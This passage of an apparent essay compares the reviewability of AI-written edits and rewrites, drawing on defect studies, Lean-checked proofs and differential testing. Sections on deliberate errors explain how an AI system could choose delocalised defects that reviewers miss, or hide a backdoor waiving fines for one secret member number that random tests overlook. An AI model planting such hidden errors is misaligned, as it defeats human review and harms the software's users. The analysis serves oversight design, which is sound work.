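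Changing existing lines was riskier than adding new ones, but only in very small changes. About 5% of one-line modifications were faulty, compared with 2% of one-line insertions. In larger changes, insertions caused more errors, perhaps because programmers are more careful with existing code. If that ratio of 2.5 did apply to the 31-line edit, the edit's advantage would be 10.

Purushothaman and Perry also state that roughly 40% of bug fixes introduced new bugs. This figure seems to cover only lines that somebody later changed again, so it is weak evidence about bug fixes in general.

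Research on churn, the amount of code that changes between two versions, suggests that the changed share of a program matters more than the number of changed lines. In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, Nagappan and Ball compared 2,465 compiled components of Windows Server 2003 before and after a major update. Components with a larger share of added or changed lines had more defects per 1,000 lines (a rank correlation of 0.88). Absolute measures, such as the number of changed lines, together explained only about 5% of the variation in defect density. However, these defects could be anywhere in the component, and a component that is already faulty needs more fixes, which also count as churn.

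Selby (2005), in *Enabling reuse-based software development of large-scale systems*, found a similar pattern in 2,954 modules of NASA software. Modules reused without revision had the fewest faults per line. Modules with at least a quarter of their code revised took the most effort to correct, even more than new modules. Thomas, Delis and Basili (1997), in *An Analysis of Errors in a Reuse-Oriented Development Environment*, suggest that heavy revision might go wrong because it alters the original design and the programmer may remove too much or too little of the old component. A 31-line edit changes only 6% of a 490-line program, but four such edits in different places would reach Selby's threshold of a quarter.

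These studies concern human programmers, but their results may also apply to AI agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found no sign that AI-written changes systematically introduce more defects than human ones. Agents differed, though. Projects reverted changes by Claude Code 32% less often than changes by people, and changes by OpenHands, another agent, 34% more often.

The kind of edit also matters. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, looked for breaking changes, which can stop other code from working with a program, for instance by renaming a function. They counted the share of changed files with at least one possible break:

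| Purpose of the change | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.9% | 7.7% |
| Bug fix | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Refactoring | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Routine upkeep | 9.4% | 5.0% |

Refactoring often renames things on purpose, so not all of these are mistakes. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size of the change. Still, by this measure, agents' bug fixes were no riskier than their new features, while their refactorings were more than twice as risky, so a single multiplier for all edits hides the difference between bug fixes and refactorings.

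### Longer edits, hidden defects and fifty edits

If over-editing triples the edit to 93 lines, the edit contains three times as many defects. If reviewers still detect defects at the same rate as in the small change, the advantage falls to about 8. If detection also drops to 35%, the advantage is about 5. The right figure is probably between the two. Over-editing that spreads to more files may do more harm, because Rahman and colleagues found that each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by 8.7%.

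The model also leaves out defects outside the diff. Some of these are new and caused by the edit, such as the wrong reminders after the sort was removed. If one edit in ten causes such a defect and the reviewer never finds it, the advantage falls to 18. If every edit causes one, it falls to 5. Purushothaman and Perry counted only errors in the changed lines, so their figures don't show how common these defects are.

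Other defects were already in the baseline before the edit. According to Thomas and colleagues, an earlier NASA study found that components intended for reuse without changes had about a tenth of the error rate of new code, which was still significant. If the same ratio holds for the library's program, its 459 unchanged lines contain 0.9 defects, and nobody looks for them. These defects belong in the total if the question is how many faults the program has in use.

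A program is seldom edited only once. Over fifty edits of 31 lines each, 12.7 defects would get through, twice as many as from writing the program once.

| Assumption changed | Defects escaped with edits | Advantage over the new program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 25 |
| 2.5 times as many defects per edited line | 0.64 | 10 |
| Edit three times as long, 35% detection | 1.2 | 5 |
| Old defects in the unchanged lines | 1.2 | 5 |
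| Fifty edits | 12.7 | 0.5 |

Only the last assumption erases the advantage by itself, and it does so at about 25 edits. Any other would do so only if the edit had 25 times as many defects per line or caused about six unnoticed defects elsewhere. But the middle three, none of which is far-fetched, together reduce the advantage to about 1.7.

The comparison with fifty edits is a little unfair, because the program written once would also have to change. If the AI system rewrote it for each of the fifty requests, almost 320 new defects would get past review in total. The final version would contain only 6.4 of them, because each rewrite discards the old mistakes along with the old code, whereas old mistakes remain after an edit until somebody repairs them.

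People do find defects by using a program, though. If they fix a tenth of the remaining ones between edits, the edited program never has more than about 2.5 escaped defects, fewer than a fresh rewrite would have. Over many changes, editing keeps its advantage only if people fix defects as fast as new edits add them.

### One serious defect can outweigh many small ones

In the model, a misspelled message and a leaked password each count as one defect. Suppose each defect that escapes from the new program takes an hour to put right, for an expected repair time of 6.4 hours. Suppose nine in ten of those that escape from the edit also take an hour, but the tenth exposes the members' records and takes 1,000 hours. The expected repair time for the edit is then about 26 hours, four times as long, even though 25 times fewer defects escape.

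Edits might be more dangerous in this way because they alter software that people already depend on. Debian's edit was one example, and Purushothaman and Perry mention another, in which changing a single character cost a company $1.6 billion. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) gives better evidence than such stories. It found 413 changes with security flaws among 267,046 review requests, and modified files were more likely than new files to contain such flaws. But the likelihood also rose with the number of changed lines, which favours small edits.

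A team could add severity to the model by estimating the harm a defect could do in each part of the program. These estimates would be guesswork, but even crude ones would rank a defect in the password checks as more harmful than one in the monthly report.

### Errors chosen to escape notice

In the model, defects are accidents that occur at a steady rate, and reviewers find them at a steady rate. Neither assumption holds if an AI system inserts an error deliberately. The system needs only one error, so the number of new lines no longer predicts the number of defects.

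The average detection rate also stops being useful. In the larger feature change on jEdit, participants found 35% of all defects but only 21% of the delocalised ones. An AI system with this information would choose a delocalised defect, and it could probably find one that reviewers miss even more often. A short diff leaves fewer places to hide an error, but removing one necessary line may be enough.

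The risk then depends heavily on how reviewers respond when they discover an error. Suppose they catch 59% of deliberate errors, which is a generous assumption. If they treat each one as an ordinary mistake and let the AI system continue, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 93% (1 − 0.59⁵). If the first discovery ends the system's access, the chance falls to 41%, because the first attempt has to succeed. But a reviewer who finds two inputs in the wrong order usually can't tell whether the AI system swapped them carelessly or deliberately, and no team would shut down a useful system over every careless mistake.

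## When is new work easier to check than an edit?

The argument for edits is that they take less reading, so it is weaker when people can check new work without reading all of it. They can do this when they have a precise specification and a program that tests the work against it, or when the new version should behave just like an old one. Some new work, like the six-line fine function, is also short enough to read in full. Small pieces of new code are probably about as easy to review as small edits.

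### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He used Claude to produce the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 17 years of full-time work to read it.

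The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, for four reasons:

- experts had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics;
- dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof;
- two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement;
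- several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the exported proof.

Only the first of these needs a mathematician's judgement, and it concerns a few lines. The length of the proof made the rest slower but no less reliable. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to compile an earlier 13-million-line AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic provided one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

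On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. A diff between the two versions would have been useless, but nobody needed one because people could rerun the checks. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checkers accepted the short version in a five-hour run.

The proof is still hard to understand. Rubinstein's draft guide to it has 265 pages and relies on thirteen hypotheses that the guide doesn't fully prove. That is a problem for mathematicians who want to know why the theorem is true, but it doesn't make the theorem less certain. A library's maintainers would need to understand 17 million lines of software, because somebody would have to repair and change them.

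### What people still had to inspect

Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, in ordinary notation, is:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½

Here s is a complex number and ζ is the zeta function. The release proves five theorems, some of them about a more general version of the hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of statements, or 24 with the list of axioms. Axioms are assumptions that a proof may use without proving them, and they matter because a proof could assume what it is supposed to show. Rubinstein found that this one used only Lean's three standard axioms.

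Every clause of such a statement needs care. The zeta function is zero at −2, −4 and so on, so the statement would be false if it didn't exclude those numbers. The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one for every input, and Mathlib's definition gives about −0.977. If that artificial value had been zero, a statement that didn't exclude 1 would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. An early formal version didn't exclude 1, and two mathematicians pointed out the problem.

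Xena gives a simpler example. Someone might state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3" for all natural numbers. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles, although no proof of it would.

People must also check the definitions behind the statement. Experts had done this for the zeta function. But a recent AI-written proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry, relies on around 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these. Reading all the definitions at 500 lines an hour would take about 11 hours, which would be a better use of a reviewer's time than reading the proof. Sometimes the formal statement isn't the advertised theorem. Of 290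 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

Finally, reviewers have to trust the checker. AI systems found several bugs in Lean's own checker in 2026, and people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen an AI agent try this without being asked, but wrote a new checker with Claude and proved that it can't accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a fault in the software that compiles and runs this checker could still cause a wrong answer. A second version in another programming language reduces this risk, since the same fault is unlikely to occur in both. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran the checkers on an exported file that could not execute code, in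 case the original contained something malicious.

These precautions matter for oversight because they don't depend on the AI system's intentions. A reviewer may overlook a deliberately hidden error in a program, but a sound proof checker rejects a false step whether the AI system made it by accident or on purpose.

### Why most work has no such checker

Software can have machine-checked proofs too. In early 2026, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the proven code, but two faults elsewhere. A tiny file that listed a false, enormous size could crash the archive reader, which nobody had verified,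 and Lean's supporting software could write beyond the memory it had reserved.

The proof covered only what its specification stated. That guarantee alone would also hold for a program that returned every file unchanged and compressed nothing. Someone has to think of everything the program should do, and *The Specification Spectrum* argues that proving a program completely correct first requires a flawless and comprehensive specification. For the library, someone would have to decide whether closed days count as late, who may search old loans and what happens when two people return the same book. The specification might become nearly as long as the program, and then reading it instead of the program would save little effort.

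In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. That seems plausible if AI systems write the proofs, which used to take experts a long time. But if they also write the specifications, a person still has to read those. Progress so far is uneven. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026), de Moura described a 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic's AI agents had built in two weeks and noted that nobody was formally verifying it.

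Documents are even harder to check. A program can check that a contract defines its terms and that the sums in a budget add up, but not that the contract is fair or that the budget pays for the right things. A lawyer reviewing tracked changes to an accepted contract has a much better starting point than one reviewing a new contract.

### The same inputs for old and new

When a new version should behave like an old one, the old version can serve as the specification. In differential testing, a program gives both versions the same inputs and reports any difference in their outputs. The library could test its new fine function like this:

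```python
for days in range(-5, 400):
    for rate in (0, 10, 25):
        for cap in (0, 500, 1000):
            if new_fee(days, rate, cap) != old_fee(days, rate, cap):
                print(days, rate, cap)
```

This makes 3,645 comparisons. With the two-day grace period, it prints eight lines, all for books one or two days late, as the library asked. The reviewer reads those eight lines however long the function is, so the method works equally well for an edit and a complete rewrite.

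*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how the developers of Ladybird, an open-source web browser, used this method for an AI rewrite. Claude Code and Codex translated part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. This part reads a web page's code, builds a tree of its structure and turns the tree into simpler instructions. Kling required the C++ and Rust versions to produce identical trees and instructions, byte for byte.

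The translation produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, work that Kling estimates would have taken months by hand. It caused no new failures in more than 65,000 tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running at once and compared their output for all the JavaScript they encountered. Kling directed the work, choosing what to translate and giving the AI systems hundreds of small instructions. Because the two versions had to produce identical output, the Rust version copies patterns from the C++ version, and Kling admits that the Rust code needs simplifying later.

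Running the original and edited programs on many inputs can reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) compared 3,538 AI refactorings with the original programs, using at least 1,000 inputs for each. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the refactorings behaved differently from the original, and just over a fifth of these had passed the existing tests. Newer models may do better than the older ones studied, but that would not make the tests any better at catching faults.

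### What matching outputs can hide

Comparing a translated program with its original can reveal only the faults that the tested inputs trigger. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, tested the published output of eleven AI translation systems and found 160 defects. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of these, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would have exposed the fault.

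One function was supposed to compute n(2n − 1), but the translation computed n². For n = 3, the results are 15 and 9. The system's model checker, a tool that tries to prove properties of a program, could choose only 0 or 1 for n, and the two formulas agree for both values. The checker also recorded a pass without ever reaching the comparison.

Other checks compared too little of the output. One looked only at whether a test program reported success, which the program did even when its tests failed. Hassnain's own comparisons also missed bugs, catching between 20% and 91% of those planted, depending on the system. In the system where they caught only 20%, about two thirds of the missed bugs that might have mattered were in code that no input had reached.

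Differential testing also treats the old program's mistakes as correct. In one of Hassnain's cases, the translation was right and the original wrong, but the method counted the difference as a defect. It can't check new features, because the old version doesn't have them. It also doesn't show whether the code is readable or whether a requested difference is wise. For example, the fine for a book three days late hasn't changed, so the eight lines from the fine function don't show that the fine now jumps from nothing to three days' worth.

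An AI system could deliberately hide unwanted behavior in cases that random tests are likely to miss. For example, it could make the new function waive every fine for one secret ten-digit member number. A test of a million random member numbers would have about one chance in 10,000 of including it. Someone reading the function would probably notice the trick at once, so the team should both test and read sensitive code.

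### When the baseline isn't worth keeping

An edit preserves the old design, including whatever is wrong with it. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Its developers kept fixing crashes and memory leaks one at a time. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated the whole program into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. Anthropic owns Bun and made the models that did the translation.

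The rewrite added more than a million lines, and nobody reviewed it as an ordinary diff. Two AI reviewers looked for faults in each piece, Sumner read much of the old and new code side by side, and the team ran the program's existing tests. The tests didn't depend on the programming language and made more than a million checks. According to Bun, the new version fixed 128 old bugs but introduced 19 known regressions, all since repaired. Most of the regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, which a person comparing the two versions is likely to miss. heise's *AI Porting* reports complaints that the developers had changed some old tests so that the Rust version would pass. Any test they changed for that reason no longer checked the old behaviour independently.

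A sound baseline can also be a poor place for a particular edit. Suppose the library introduces special fines for DVDs and maps. DVDs have no grace period and cost twice as much per day, and maps have four times the usual cap. An AI system can patch the old function:

```diff
-def late_fee(days_late, daily_rate, cap):
+def late_fee(days_late, daily_rate, cap, kind="book"):
     grace_days = 2
-    if days_late <= grace_days:
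+    if days_late <= 0 or (days_late <= grace_days and kind != "dvd"):
         return 0
     fee = days_late * daily_rate
-    return min(fee, cap)
+    if kind == "dvd":
+        fee = fee * 2
+    return min(fee, cap * 4 if kind == "map" else cap)
```

Or it can write a replacement:

```python
RULES = {  # grace days, rate factor, cap factor
    "book": (2, 1, 1),
    "dvd": (0, 2, 1),
    "map": (2, 1, 4),
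}

def late_fee(days_late, daily_rate, cap, kind="book"):
    grace, rate_factor, cap_factor = RULES[kind]
    if days_late <= grace:
        return 0
    return min(days_late * daily_rate * rate_factor, cap * cap_factor)
```

The replacement has ten lines of code and the patch changes eight, but a librarian could check the replacement's table without reading the rest. Differential testing could confirm that the fines for books haven't changed. But for an item that isn't in the table, such as a magazine, the patch charges the book rate, while the replacement crashes. Selby's finding that heavily revised modules took more effort to correct than new ones suggests that the problem with heavy edits isn't limited to small examples.

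Some tasks have no baseline. If the library wants its first program for booking meeting rooms, a rule that allows only edits either forbids the work or treats an empty file as the baseline, which gives no protection. People can instead agree on a design first and then review the program in pieces.

### What an edit-only rule costs

The best argument against an edit-only rule is that it may block the most valuable work. Sumner estimates that rewriting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, and says that the team would never have done it. An edit-only rule would therefore have left them repairing the same kinds of memory bugs indefinitely. AI agents did the rewrite in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 in computing at list prices. Reading all 780,000 lines of the new program at 500 lines an hour would have taken another 1,560 hours, about a quarter of the time the engineers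 would have needed to rewrite it by hand.

The best argument for the rule is that unchecked work isn't yet useful. People shouldn't count an AI system's 11 days of work as time saved if they don't know what the result does. At Bun, 19 regressions got past the tests and every reviewer. Most work on established software consists of changes, so the rule would seldom hinder it. Ladybird's approach suggests that a team can do an ambitious rewrite one part at a time while the old version keeps running. Sumner rejected this for Bun because an incremental rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts, and that code needs reviewing too.

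How much a team loses by restricting an AI system to edits therefore depends largely on the exceptions it allows. If the team lets the system write new work whenever an independent check exists, it can still get proofs and many translations. It mainly gives up, or delays, large new programs that nobody has a good way to check.

| Situation | Form of output easiest to check |
|---|---|
| Small change to a sound baseline | An edit, shown with the code that depends on it |
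| Vetted specification and a trustworthy automatic checker | New work of any length |
| Same behaviour in a new language or design | A new version, tested against the old one on the same inputs |
| Baseline with the same kind of fault in many places | Replacement of one part at a time, with a list of intended differences |
| Patch that would add many special cases to a function | A new function, compared with the old one |
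| Contract or policy that people have already accepted | Tracked changes, with the full text at hand |
| Short task with no baseline | A whole artifact that one person can read in a sitting |
| Long task with no baseline or checker | A design for people to approve, then small pieces of new work |
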